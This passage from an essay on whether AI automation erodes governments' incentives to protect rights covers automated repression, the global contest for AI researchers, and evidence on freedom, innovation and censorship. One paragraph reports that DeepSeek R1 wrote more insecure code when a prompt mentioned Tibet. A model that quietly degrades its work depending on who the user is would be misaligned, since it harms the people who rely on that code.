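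Recruiters already value some skills more than others. St Petersburg cut its own enlistment bonus to 400,000 roubles in November, but recruitment staff told callers that drone operators might get another 600,000 (Meduza, *St. Petersburg cuts military enlistment bonus to 400,000 rubles*, 2026). As machines take over more of the fighting, the best terms may go to the people who can operate them.

### What automated police and armies would remove

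Automated forces would weaken the restraint that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the chance that soldiers and police will refuse an order or change sides. Eibl and Hertog list such defections among the main dangers a ruler faces when using repression, and the tsar fell because of them. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* compares autonomous weapons to the old imperial practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group so that they would be less reluctant to use force. Machines could give rulers this advantage on a much larger scale and would be hard to bribe.

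Automation could also make repression cheaper. Acemoglu and colleagues leave this out of their model, but note that it would strengthen their conclusion. Suppose automation cut the cost of repression from 10 per cent of output to 2 per cent, and its risk of failure from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. In a fully automated economy, owners would then prefer a coup to any tax above about 3 per cent, instead of 15. Chinese local governments already buy facial recognition technology after unrest.

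Police work may also be easier to automate than war. A drone that follows unarmed protesters does not have to survive jamming and missiles from a great power. A government might then stop depending on its police while it still needed soldiers, and the soldiers might accept payment for themselves, as Russia's do. Rivalry would still give the ruler a reason to treat his army well, but most citizens would lose the protection they had when he needed people to police them.

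Some commenters on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* doubt that machines could do all this. One argues that a ruler unwilling to kill or expel a truly hostile population could not secure mines and factories against it with any practical number of robots, so he would still need people to see his government as legitimate. Another replies that the ruler's willingness to kill or expel people is what matters. The argument for legitimacy is also stronger today, while the economy still needs people, because a ruler who drives them out destroys much of what he wanted to control.

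Fully automating the army could be risky for a ruler with a foreign rival. A single software flaw might let an enemy disable much of an automated army in an hour, whereas human soldiers rarely all change sides at once. A ruler who feared this would have good reason to keep some human troops in reserve. He would need their loyalty, but he could buy it if there were few enough of them.

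## Whether competition for skilled people still protects rights

A government that has automated most jobs may still depend on the few people who can build its AI. In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million to change employers. People this scarce can usually find work abroad, so a country that mistreats them strengthens its rivals. The risk that they will leave may protect them from their rulers more than it ever protected skilled people in the past. Other citizens benefit only if the researchers insist on protections that a government cannot easily give to researchers alone.

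### Where AI researchers work

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts people outside China who have produced AI research, datasets or models. In 2025 the United States had 220,520 of these "authors and inventors", more than four times as many as second-placed India. Even in the United States, they make up fewer than one in 1,500 residents.

The number of researchers moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017 and by 80 per cent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). If both figures are right, arrivals a year earlier were still at about 55 per cent of their 2017 level, so roughly half of the decline came in the last year. Part of the decline may be a delay in the data, since people can take a while to publish from a new address. More researchers still enter the country than leave it, according to Fortune (2026).

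Most top Chinese AI researchers who had already settled in the United States have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers who had taken their first degrees in China, were at American institutions in 2019, and had a paper at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company that makes the Kimi models.

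A Hoover Institution (2026) study by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of 356 researchers who wrote papers for DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. Among those who had worked in more than one country, 70.3 per cent ended up in China. That figure overstates how often researchers return, because a sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers includes many people who returned and misses most of those who stayed in America. The more important finding is that 145 of the 271 researchers with known affiliations had spent their entire careers at Chinese institutions.

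China may be gaining more from people who never leave than from people who come back. In a sample of 675 researchers from the 2019 NeurIPS AI conference, 59 per cent worked at American institutions and 11 per cent at Chinese ones. When the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, repeated the study for 2022, the American share had fallen to 42 per cent and the Chinese share had risen to 28 per cent. China made these gains without expanding political rights for its researchers or anyone else.

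### How governments try to attract them

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main American work visas for skilled foreigners. Twenty Democratic state attorneys general sued. On 8 June 2026 a federal judge struck the fee down as a tax that Congress had never authorised, and on 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling while the government appealed (Raymond 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Competition with China had not stopped the White House from making foreign engineers much more expensive to hire. American courts stopped it by enforcing limits on presidential power that have nothing to do with the market for talent.

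In October 2025, China introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign graduates in science and technology apply without a job offer. Many Chinese people complained online that their own graduates were struggling to find work. Competition for talent can thus divide specialists from the public as well as unite them. The resentment might have mattered more in a country where voters could punish the government.

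European governments have mostly offered money. In May 2025 the European Commission announced "Choose Europe", with €500 million over three years to attract researchers, and Britain followed in June with a £54 million fund. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also promised to write the freedom of scientific research into EU law. That promise comes closest to what the fragmentation thesis predicts, because it would cover researchers who already live in Europe as well as new arrivals, but it would protect only one profession, in countries whose citizens already have free speech.

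The Gulf states offer secure long-term residency to people who would otherwise depend on an employer for permission to stay. The United Arab Emirates' "golden visa", introduced in 2019, lasts up to ten years, needs no employer as sponsor and lets holders bring their families. Saudi Arabia has a similar scheme called premium residency. Abu Dhabi also has a university devoted to AI, whose president came from Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh.

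### How China tries to keep them

A government that fears losing its researchers can also stop them from leaving. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that China had begun requiring top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. Such rules had previously applied mainly to managers of state firms, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, says that by September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval too, even for short trips. The approval requirement is not a complete travel ban, and it is unclear how many families it affects.

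A separate regulation, in force since 15 September 2026, applies to every Chinese citizen (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, published in translation by Sinocism, 2026). It allows central government departments to bar people from leaving the country for breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The same article limits two other kinds of exit ban to between six months and three years, but sets no limit for this one. Officials must normally give written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but they need not tell the person anything if that could affect national security.

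Song and Guan, lawyers at Han Kun, read the regulation as requiring an actual violation and say nobody may be kept in China merely because of their occupation or employer. But the travel approvals that Bloomberg describes do seem to depend on a person's job, so this reading offers AI staff little reassurance. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that the authorities could define the relevant offences vaguely and adjust them easily, and that outsiders will learn how far the rules reach only from actual cases (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

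The formula based on Bates and Lien's work helps explain why such travel controls appeal to rulers. If 30 per cent of a ruler's researchers would emigrate without better treatment, and travel controls reduce that to 3 per cent, a concession prevents only a tenth as much loss as before. Hirschman's comparison of Ireland with East Germany applies here, although China's controls are far milder than the Berlin Wall.

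Exit controls also have drawbacks. A researcher who cannot leave may do less than her best, and officials will find it hard to tell because good research is difficult to measure. Chinese researchers abroad may also hesitate to return if they might not be allowed to leave again. China could lose people like Yang this way, which gives Beijing some reason for restraint. But the risk is smaller for a country that trains most of its researchers at home.

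### What researchers want

The best survey evidence is a few years old. In *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences where they might move and why. Professional opportunities came first among their reasons, followed by lifestyle and culture, the political climate, and personal relationships. The United States was the most popular destination, ahead of Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France. All five are democracies, but they also have strong universities and technology companies, so the ranking does not show how much the researchers would have given up to live in a democracy.

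"Political climate" may also refer to researchers' personal experiences, as well as to elections. Since 2018, Chinese researchers in the United States have faced long visa delays and suspicion of espionage, and several prosecutions of Chinese scientists have collapsed. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Many Chinese researchers are afraid to travel because officials might not let them back in, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). One researcher, Yao Shunyu, stayed in the United States but left Anthropic for Google, partly because Anthropic's leaders had publicly called China a serious security threat.

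Skilled people care about safety from arbitrary treatment, which is one of the things rights provide. Some have moved to a country with fewer political rights to find that safety, or for better work. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports a study of scientists in all fields, which found that the number returning to China from abroad rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. China's laboratories improved greatly over the same period, which probably explains more of the rise than events in America do.

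Where AI researchers live also suggests that they do not insist on being able to vote the government out. Stanford HAI finds the highest concentrations in Switzerland, with 110.5 authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants, and Singapore, with 109.5. Swiss citizens vote on national laws several times a year, while one party has governed Singapore since 1959. The United Arab Emirates has 28.4 per 100,000, slightly more than France. India, a democracy, sends more AI researchers abroad than any other country, according to ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026). Singapore does have reliable courts and little corruption, and researchers may well insist on those.

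### Whether the public benefits

The United Arab Emirates has shown that a government can attract many skilled people without giving its own citizens more rights. Dubai alone issued about 158,000 golden visas in 2023. Holders gain long-term residence, but they cannot vote, and the government can cancel the visa. Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati engineer with a master's degree from the University of Colorado, had the kind of skills the country was recruiting abroad. He still received a ten-year prison sentence in 2018 for criticising the authorities online, and another long sentence in a mass trial in 2024.

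The model of state power above predicts privileges of this kind, but specialists might eventually want more. They have spouses and children, they read about cases like Mansoor's, and they know that a favour lasts only as long as the ruler finds it useful. A law that millions of people rely on is harder to withdraw than a visa, because many more people will object. On this argument, the surest way for a government to reassure a few thousand researchers is to accept legal limits on how it treats everyone.

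How much skilled people care about rights depends on how long they plan to stay. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the government will turn against her. By that estimate, her chance of remaining safe is 86 per cent over a three-year contract but only 36 per cent over twenty years. She has good reason to care about the country's courts and its treatment of critics if she wants to raise a family there, but a high salary may be enough if she plans to save money and leave. A government can therefore recruit skilled people without meeting a demand for rights by hiring them for short periods and replacing them.

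Families can also weaken specialists' bargaining position. An executive whose children need permission to travel has more to lose by annoying the officials who grant it.

Technology workers in democracies have sometimes used their leverage for the public's benefit. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. The employees had won a company policy, which Google could withdraw as easily as a ruler can cancel a visa. They could also already speak and organise freely, whereas few engineers in Abu Dhabi or Beijing would risk a similar protest.

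China's new regulation suggests that competition for talent can even reduce the rights of people outside that competition. The government was worried about losing a few specialists, but it gave itself a power over everyone. The regulation's rules on technology could in principle affect a factory technician or an exporter as well as an AI researcher. Miles Zheng, a Beijing resident, said he felt no panic until his social media filled with warnings about 15 September, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Most Chinese citizens will probably never face an exit ban under these rules.

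### How long AI research will need people

AI researchers are automating their own work. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) reports a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. They said they used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50 per cent more productive, up from 20 per cent. Yet most said they could completely hand over no more than a fifth of their work. The figures date from August 2025 and are the respondents' own estimates, which can be too generous.

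Google DeepMind has published a more direct measurement of how much AI is speeding up AI training. Its AlphaEvolve system, announced in May 2025, found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their total training time by 1 per cent.

In its February 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 staff it surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic has released considerably stronger models since then, so this finding may already be out of date. OpenAI has said it aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

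Automation could at first make researchers more valuable. Suppose a project takes a team 100 days, and AI learns to do half the work almost instantly. The team now finishes in 50 days, so each member produces twice as much. If AI does 90 per cent of the work, each produces ten times as much, and at 99 per cent a hundred times as much. A country that lost one of these researchers to a rival would lose far more than it would today. But their bargaining power would disappear quite suddenly once AI could also do the last 1 per cent.

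But this assumes that the team never has to wait for chips. Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers and just enough compute for all their experiments. If AI lets each researcher run ten times as many experiments while the supply of compute only doubles, 200 people can use all of it. The other 800 could emigrate without slowing the work. A rival whose chips were already fully used would have little reason to compete for them, because they would not help it much.

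A ruler can look after 200 people individually. He can pay them whatever they ask, give their families good schools and excuse them from laws that apply to others. He can also watch them closely and forbid them to travel. As the group shrinks, he may value brilliance less and trustworthiness more, since one disloyal researcher could steal a model or alter its behaviour. A talented critic of the government would then be a poor candidate, whichever country she came from.

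Chip engineers may keep their bargaining power longer than AI researchers, because much of what they know comes from years of running delicate machines, and robots would have to learn that work in real factories.

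## Whether freer societies still innovate faster

In August 1948 the Soviet government made the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, official doctrine. Universities dismissed their geneticists and stopped teaching the subject. The plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov had died in prison in 1943 after opposing Lysenko, and genetics did not regain its place in Soviet science until the mid-1960s. Physicists did better because Stalin wanted an atomic bomb. In 1949 officials prepared a conference to condemn relativity and quantum theory as "idealist", then cancelled it. By a widely told account, scientists on the bomb project warned that they could not build the bomb without these theories, and Stalin said to leave the physicists alone because he could always shoot them later.

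If free countries invent more, protecting rights could strengthen a state even after it stops needing most people's labour. In the model of state power above, this benefit is part of h, which had to exceed about 11 per cent for protection to make the state stronger overall once labour no longer mattered. The Soviet cases suggest that freedom helps science, but also that a ruler with a dangerous rival may give it only to the scientists he needs.

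### Why freedom should help, and what AI changes

Scientists who can criticise each other find mistakes sooner, and governments need criticism too. In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, local officials who feared for their careers reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain as if the reports were true. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, questioned the policy in 1959. Mao dismissed him, and the famine, which killed tens of millions of people, went on for about two more years. A free press might have exposed the false reports, and voters could have removed Mao.

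Markets bring out knowledge that no official could collect by asking. Goldstein and Salib take this argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek and ask whether it still holds with advanced AI. Prices combine information scattered among millions of people, and computers may learn to do that as well as markets do. But much of the information is tacit, meaning people cannot put it into words. A shopper may not know how much extra she would pay for a phone with a better battery until she sees both phones with their prices. Goldstein and Salib do not see how an AI planner could get such knowledge without offering people real choices at real prices.

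This is a stronger case for markets than for rights. Workers hold some of the tacit knowledge, and it would lose its value as machines took over their jobs. Consumers' knowledge would still matter, but mainly for satisfying consumers, which does little to help a country overtake a rival. China has also let markets set most prices since the 1990s without giving its citizens free speech or a vote.

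Goldstein and Salib concede that AI weakens one familiar argument for democracy. If each voter is more likely than not to pick the better policy, the majority of a large group is far more reliable than any single voter. With 101 independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But a vote would add little if an AI adviser were already right 98 per cent of the time. And if the voters all asked the same AI, they would make the same mistakes, so adding more voters would not make the majority more reliable.

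However, they think the power to correct errors becomes more valuable. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. Governments will make more mistakes the more uncertain the future is, and a dictator who lived much longer thanks to better medicine could keep a bad policy in place for longer.

Fast growth would make such mistakes very expensive. Suppose a bad policy cuts a country's growth from 30 per cent a year to 20. If voters replace the government after four years, the economy is 27 per cent smaller than it would have been. If a dictator keeps the policy for twenty years, it is 80 per cent smaller. But a dictator who sees a foreign rival pulling ahead may not wait that long. Prussia's king changed course soon after Napoleon crushed his army.

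AI might also give a ruler some of the information he could once get only from a free press. Satellites and software can estimate a harvest without relying on officials' reports. But the people who build the system may fear him as much as Mao's officials feared Mao, and they can train it to report what he wants to hear.

### Academic freedom and patents

*Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) tests part of this argument on 157 countries between 1900 and 2015. Its measure of academic freedom draws on more than 2,000 experts, who rated how freely scholars could choose their research, exchange findings, run their universities and criticise the government. The paper compares these ratings with patent applications, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year.

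Countries where academic freedom rose by one standard deviation, roughly a third of the scale, had 41 per cent more patent applications two years later. Their patents also attracted 29 per cent more citations five years later, even after adjusting for the number of patents. Adding income, population and migration to the analysis lowers the increase in applications to 32 per cent.

Countries differed widely from the average. Among the 25 countries with the most patents, the same rise in academic freedom was associated with 115 per cent more applications, while among the 82 with the fewest it was associated with about 6 per cent fewer. The figure for the leading countries is the relevant one for great-power competition, but it is so large that something besides academic freedom probably contributed. In the 1930s, for example, German academics lost their freedom, but the Nazi government also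 drove out Jewish scientists and then started a war that ruined the country.

Audretsch and colleagues tried to separate such causes by using only the part of academic freedom that they could predict from a country's earlier level of democracy or academic freedom. They estimated increases of 37 to 61 per cent. Using democracy this way works only if it affects patents solely through academic freedom, which they acknowledge researchers dispute.

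China is an obvious exception to the pattern. It scored below 0.25 in 2021, on a scale where 1 is the freest, yet its patent office received almost half of the world's applications in 2023. That count overstates China's innovation, because local governments long paid people to file patents, including many of little value. The United States' score fell by 0.15 between 2011 and 2021, slightly more than China's did.

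It is hard to say how much of this effect would survive AI, because Audretsch and colleagues had no data on how academic freedom produces it. It must work largely through researchers and the graduates they teach, so automating clerks and drivers would leave most of it intact. Automating research would remove much of it, because a machine does not censor itself for fear of prison. But the machine's owner might, and somebody would still have to be free to choose an unfashionable problem and publish an unwelcome answer. A government could give that freedom to a few hundred people and deny it to everyone else, much as Stalin did with his physicists.

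### Democracy and growth

The evidence on democracy concerns rights that cover everyone. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, covering 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because dictatorships tend to fall during recessions and new democracies then spend years recovering.

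To deal with this, the researchers allowed for each country's income in the preceding years and compared countries that became democratic with dictatorships whose economies had followed a similar path. They also used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves, so events in neighbouring countries can lead a country to democratise whatever the state of its own economy. With each method, they estimated that becoming democratic raised income per person by roughly 20 to 25 per cent after 25 years.

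The economic gain from democracy comes slowly. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years and only a little richer after ten to fifteen. A government that expected AI to decide its contest with a rival within a decade would have little reason to wait for that gain.

The paper also looks at what changed in countries that became democratic. The table gives its simplest estimates of the changes after 25 years, along with a judgement about full automation that is not from the paper.

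| What changed | Size of the change | Whether it would still add to national power |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary-school enrolment | About 20% higher | Hardly, if machines do the work |
| Child deaths | About 19% lower | Hardly, though people would live better |
| Investment as a share of GDP | About 10% higher | Yes, if democracies still invested more |
| Taxes as a share of GDP | About 17% higher | Yes, if the state could tax AI |
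| Total factor productivity | No clear change | There was no clear gain to keep |

Total factor productivity is the output that a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, and economists use it as a rough measure of innovation. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated democracy's effect on it using several methods. Their estimates ranged from about 12 per cent lower to 7 per cent higher, and they could not distinguish any of them from zero. Democracies seem to have grown richer mostly by investing more and by educating and caring for their people, and AI threatens this part of the benefit most. However, Acemoglu and colleagues caution that they cannot prove which channels mattered.

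Suppose democracy makes a country 20 per cent richer, and three quarters of this comes from schooling and health that no longer add to output. The remaining gain is about 5 per cent. Nearly three fifths of the effect would have to remain to reach the 11 per cent gain that protecting rights required in the earlier example. That threshold is somewhat too high, because the 20 per cent already accounts for any economic losses from democracy. On the other hand, GDP is only a rough guide to power.

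Investment could matter much more in an automated economy. If growth depended only on how much a country reinvested, a country that reinvested a tenth more would grow by 33 per cent a year instead of 30, and its economy would be about a quarter larger after ten years. But the estimates for investment are imprecise, and voters who had lost their wages might prefer a basic income to more data centres.

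Democracy also raised growth more in countries where more people had been to secondary school. This could mean that democracy raises growth through educated workers, in which case AI would weaken the effect. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer another explanation, that education makes people fight less over how to divide wealth. AI might weaken that effect too, by giving people more to fight over.

### When repression and innovation help each other

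Facial recognition in China shows that a government can promote innovation by restricting freedom. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines data on 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts and the software records of 7,837 facial-recognition firms.

When a prefecture (the level of government below a province) had more unrest, its security agencies bought more facial recognition technology in the next quarter. A one standard deviation increase in unrest was associated with a 0.2 standard deviation increase in purchases. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

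Some local change, such as an economic boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used data on the weather. Bad weather can keep protesters at home on a day when people elsewhere in China are protesting, and it has no obvious connection with police budgets. An algorithm chose the most useful predictors of unrest from 18 weather variables and their combinations, and the researchers then estimated how purchases responded to only the unrest that these predicted. The effect was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

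They again used weather to test whether facial recognition worked, measuring how much unrest broke out when the weather favoured it. Simply comparing places with and without the technology would be misleading, because agencies buy more of it where they expect trouble. A one-standard-deviation increase in earlier purchases cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter, or by about half where agencies had also bought cameras. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies made no clear difference. The estimate of a quarter is fairly uncertain, and its simplest version narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

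Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and more of their recruits worked at desks. This is an early, small example of a government depending less on the people who enforce its orders.

The companies also gained. After a firm won its first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent. Around half of these were for commercial customers. These firms were also about three times as likely to begin exporting as firms that had won contracts from other public bodies in similar places. Access to data may be part of the reason. One police contract in Heilongjiang, in the north-east, required a system that covered at least 30 million people, and a company can use what it learns from so many faces in products for shops and banks.

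Beraja and colleagues qualify their findings. They counted new software products, most of which are modest improvements rather than breakthroughs. They do not think that AI is the main source of China's stability, or that repression is the main reason for its success in AI. Because they studied only facial recognition, they could not tell whether the spending drew money and talent away from other fields. They point out that democracies also stimulate innovation through security spending, as the American defence research agency DARPA did with the technology behind the internet.

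Facial recognition suits an autocracy unusually well, because the police are a major customer and also supply data. A company working on new drugs or better batteries would gain much less from police records. The study is therefore stronger evidence that repression need not prevent innovation than that repression generally helps innovation.

Later work both extends and limits this finding. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial recognition from China, and more so when they faced unrest. But the political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* that people who fear punishment hide what they think, so their data are less useful to an AI. Using records of Chinese censorship, he found that an AI became worse at identifying what to censor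 as earlier censorship increased. More data of the same kind did not solve the problem, but data from freer countries helped.

### What censorship costs AI

Censorship may harm ordinary AI models as well. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that a government that controls what people publish also shapes the AI trained on it. In an earlier experiment, they trained the same kind of language software on the Chinese Wikipedia, which Beijing blocks, and on Baidu Baike, a censored online encyclopedia. The version trained on Baidu Baike associated democracy with more negative words.

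Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while the leading American models refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

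The damage can also spread to work unrelated to politics. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time in ordinary tests. When the researchers mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 per cent. CrowdStrike suspected that the increase was an accidental side effect of training the model to follow the party line.

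However, censorship does not seem to harm most of a model's abilities. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on about 300 topics that Beijing censors, and reported that the model's scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. If censorship had been holding back those abilities, removing it should have improved them. Chinese developers can also train their models on books, code and scientific papers from around the world, so free countries supply their rivals with some of the material that censorship removes at home.

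Censoring AI models probably does a ruler the most harm when he wants to understand his own society. He might learn as little from a censored model about why people are angry as Mao learned from his officials about the harvest. He could keep an uncensored model for himself, since China's content rules apply to chatbots that serve the public and not to systems an agency uses internally. But that model's information about public opinion would still come from people who are afraid to say what they think.

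### How far behind China is

If a lack of freedom seriously held back AI research, China should be far behind America. Nearly all the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, come from Chinese companies, so the gap between open and closed models roughly indicates how far China trails. Epoch AI, a research group, initially found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on its own index of overall ability. It puts the average since January 2026 at four months, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

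These estimates cover only models that the public can use, and the leading American companies have stronger ones that they have not released.

Even a short lead can be valuable if AI improves quickly. If AI's contribution to national power grew by 30 per cent a year, a three-month lead would be worth about 7 per cent. If it tripled every year, the same lead would be worth 32 per cent, well above the 11 per cent in the earlier example. But that lead is a benefit of protecting rights only if freedom produced it.

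A shortage of chips could explain the gap just as well. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work. Since 2022, American export rules have also restricted what Chinese companies can buy.

A large gap in computing power could put a country much more than three or four months behind. If the compute behind the best models grew fivefold every year and nothing else affected their quality, a developer with, say, 7 per cent as much compute would be about 20 months behind. Chinese developers trail by only a few months despite their shortage of chips. They appear to use their chips well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their political system cripples their research.

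Chinese developers succeed partly by following American ones. They can read American research and train their models on the answers of American models, which is cheaper than discovering everything themselves. The gap therefore doesn't measure how fast Chinese companies would innovate if they had nobody to follow, but it shows that a free country may not keep the benefit of its inventions for long. If a rival can copy a discovery within months, both countries gain from the freedom that produced it, and the free country gains little relative power.

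Money may matter as much as chips or freedom. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the long-run course of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Companies that give their models away may struggle to pay for the next generation. If Chinese companies fell further behind for this reason, China's political system could be blamed for a problem caused by their business model.

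Better evidence may come as China makes more chips of its own. The case that freer societies innovate faster would be stronger if China had plenty of chips and still trailed by a few months, but lack of freedom would look unimportant if the gap closed as China's chip supply grew.

Political freedom is part of the reason America and its partners have the best chips, since much of the early work on transistors and integrated circuits took place in the United States. But two of the companies the industry now depends on started in the chip business under authoritarian governments. Samsung entered the memory-chip business in 1983, when a general ruled South Korea, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC opened in February 1987, five months before Taiwan lifted martial law.

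## Whether a good rights record still wins allies and customers

A government can gain from protecting people whose work it does not need if foreigners reward it for doing so. An ally may prefer a partner that treats its citizens decently, and a company may prefer to keep its data in a country with independent courts. In the model of state power above, this foreign trust is the other part of h. Automating research would not remove the benefit, because it does not depend on the protected people contributing anything.

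### How segregation became a foreign-policy problem

In May 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled in Brown v. Board of Education that states could not segregate public schools by race. The Justice Department had filed a brief supporting the Black families who sued. In *Brown as a Cold War Case*, the legal historian Mary Dudziak (2004) points out that the department's only stated reason for taking part was that segregation harmed American foreign relations. The department argued that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who called discrimination a constant embarrassment in day-to-day diplomacy. The justices had encountered the problem themselves. When William O. Douglas visited India in 1950, the first question anyone asked him was why America tolerated lynching.

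Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, sent out news of the ruling immediately, and officials planned screenings in ninety countries of a film showing Black and white children going to school together. Every daily newspaper in India put the decision on its front page.

The brief's argument did not depend on what Black Americans could contribute to the economy or the army, so it would have been just as strong if machines had done all their work. No other Cold War case fits this channel so well.

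But foreign opinion was easy to satisfy. In 1955 the Supreme Court said that desegregation should proceed "with all deliberate speed", which let segregated districts wait. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine Black students could attend a white high school, and foreign newspapers praised him. A later Arkansas law gave officials wide discretion over which pupils could change schools, which let them keep much of the segregation. When the Court upheld such laws, newspapers that had followed Little Rock in detail did not cover the decisions. Dudziak concludes that the principle of Brown was enough to maintain American prestige, even though most southern schools remained segregated.

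The rivalry also damaged rights. In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld the prosecution of Communist Party members on evidence that they had read and discussed Marx and Engels. Officials and politicians accused civil rights activists of subversion, and many segregationists argued that racial equality would cause the discord Moscow wanted. Dudziak does not think the Cold War was good for the civil rights movement. The Cold War narrowed what activists could safely say, but gave them leverage if they stayed within those limits.

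Activists also had to create the embarrassment. Foreigners paid attention to Little Rock because local people had organised, gone to court and walked past a mob. A government that could stop people from organising would suffer much less damage to its reputation, even if it treated them worse.

### Competition between welfare states

The historian Eric Hobsbawm thought fear of communism had given Western workers social security and full employment. In *Guns and Butter?*, Obinger and Schmitt (2011) tested this idea on 16 West European countries and five members of Comecon, the Soviet-led economic bloc, between 1961 and 1989. They asked whether a country's social spending, as a share of national output, rose faster after spending had risen in the rival bloc. Their main analysis covers 588 country-years and allows for income, growth, employment, ageing and lasting differences between countries.

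When average spending in the rival bloc rose by 1 percentage point, a country's own spending rose by about 0.28 points the following year. The estimate is imprecise, and plausible values range from 0.1 to 0.47. A smaller effect remained after adjusting for countries copying others in their own bloc.

The evidence is weaker for the West alone. Obinger and Schmitt found no clear effect of communist spending on Western countries over the whole period, but a strong one in the 1970s. Countries near the Iron Curtain did not respond more than distant ones, which is odd if governments feared that their people would envy the neighbours. Something else that affected both blocs in the 1970s may explain part of the pattern, though the result held when the researchers allowed for the oil crises.

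This evidence is also about welfare rather than rights. Communist governments spent more on their people without letting them vote or speak freely, and Obinger and Schmitt argue that these governments needed to buy loyalty because they lacked democratic consent. The audience that mattered was mostly domestic, as in Oman. Some historians cited by Obinger and Schmitt think this spending helped ruin the communist economies, so it may have weakened those governments more than it strengthened them.

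### Why lenders trusted limited governments

Foreign trust can also be worth money. Schultz and Weingast (2003) argue in *The Democratic Advantage* that governments with limited powers can borrow more cheaply, which helps them win long rivalries. Lenders charge a king a high rate if he can cancel his debts at will. They accept a lower rate if they can punish leaders who default, for example through a parliament. A government that can spare £6 million a year for interest can borrow £200 million at 3 per cent but only £100 million at 6 per cent. Cheap loans also let it pay for a war over many years, without a sudden tax rise that would damage the economy.

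The argument's two cases are Britain's rivalry with France from 1688 to 1815 and the Cold War. A Hoover Institution summary adds the Dutch revolt against Spain and the long contest with Germany, and says the liberal side won every extended rivalry of the last several centuries. The list is short, and the liberal side had help. Russia, Prussia and Austria fought Napoleon alongside Britain, and the Soviet Union did most of the land fighting against Nazi Germany.

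Later evidence on borrowing is mixed. *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type* (Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh, 2012) describes a study of eighty developing countries between 1971 and 1997 in which democracies paid about the same interest as autocracies and were more likely to reschedule their debts. Another study found that credit agencies gave democracies no better ratings than similar autocracies.

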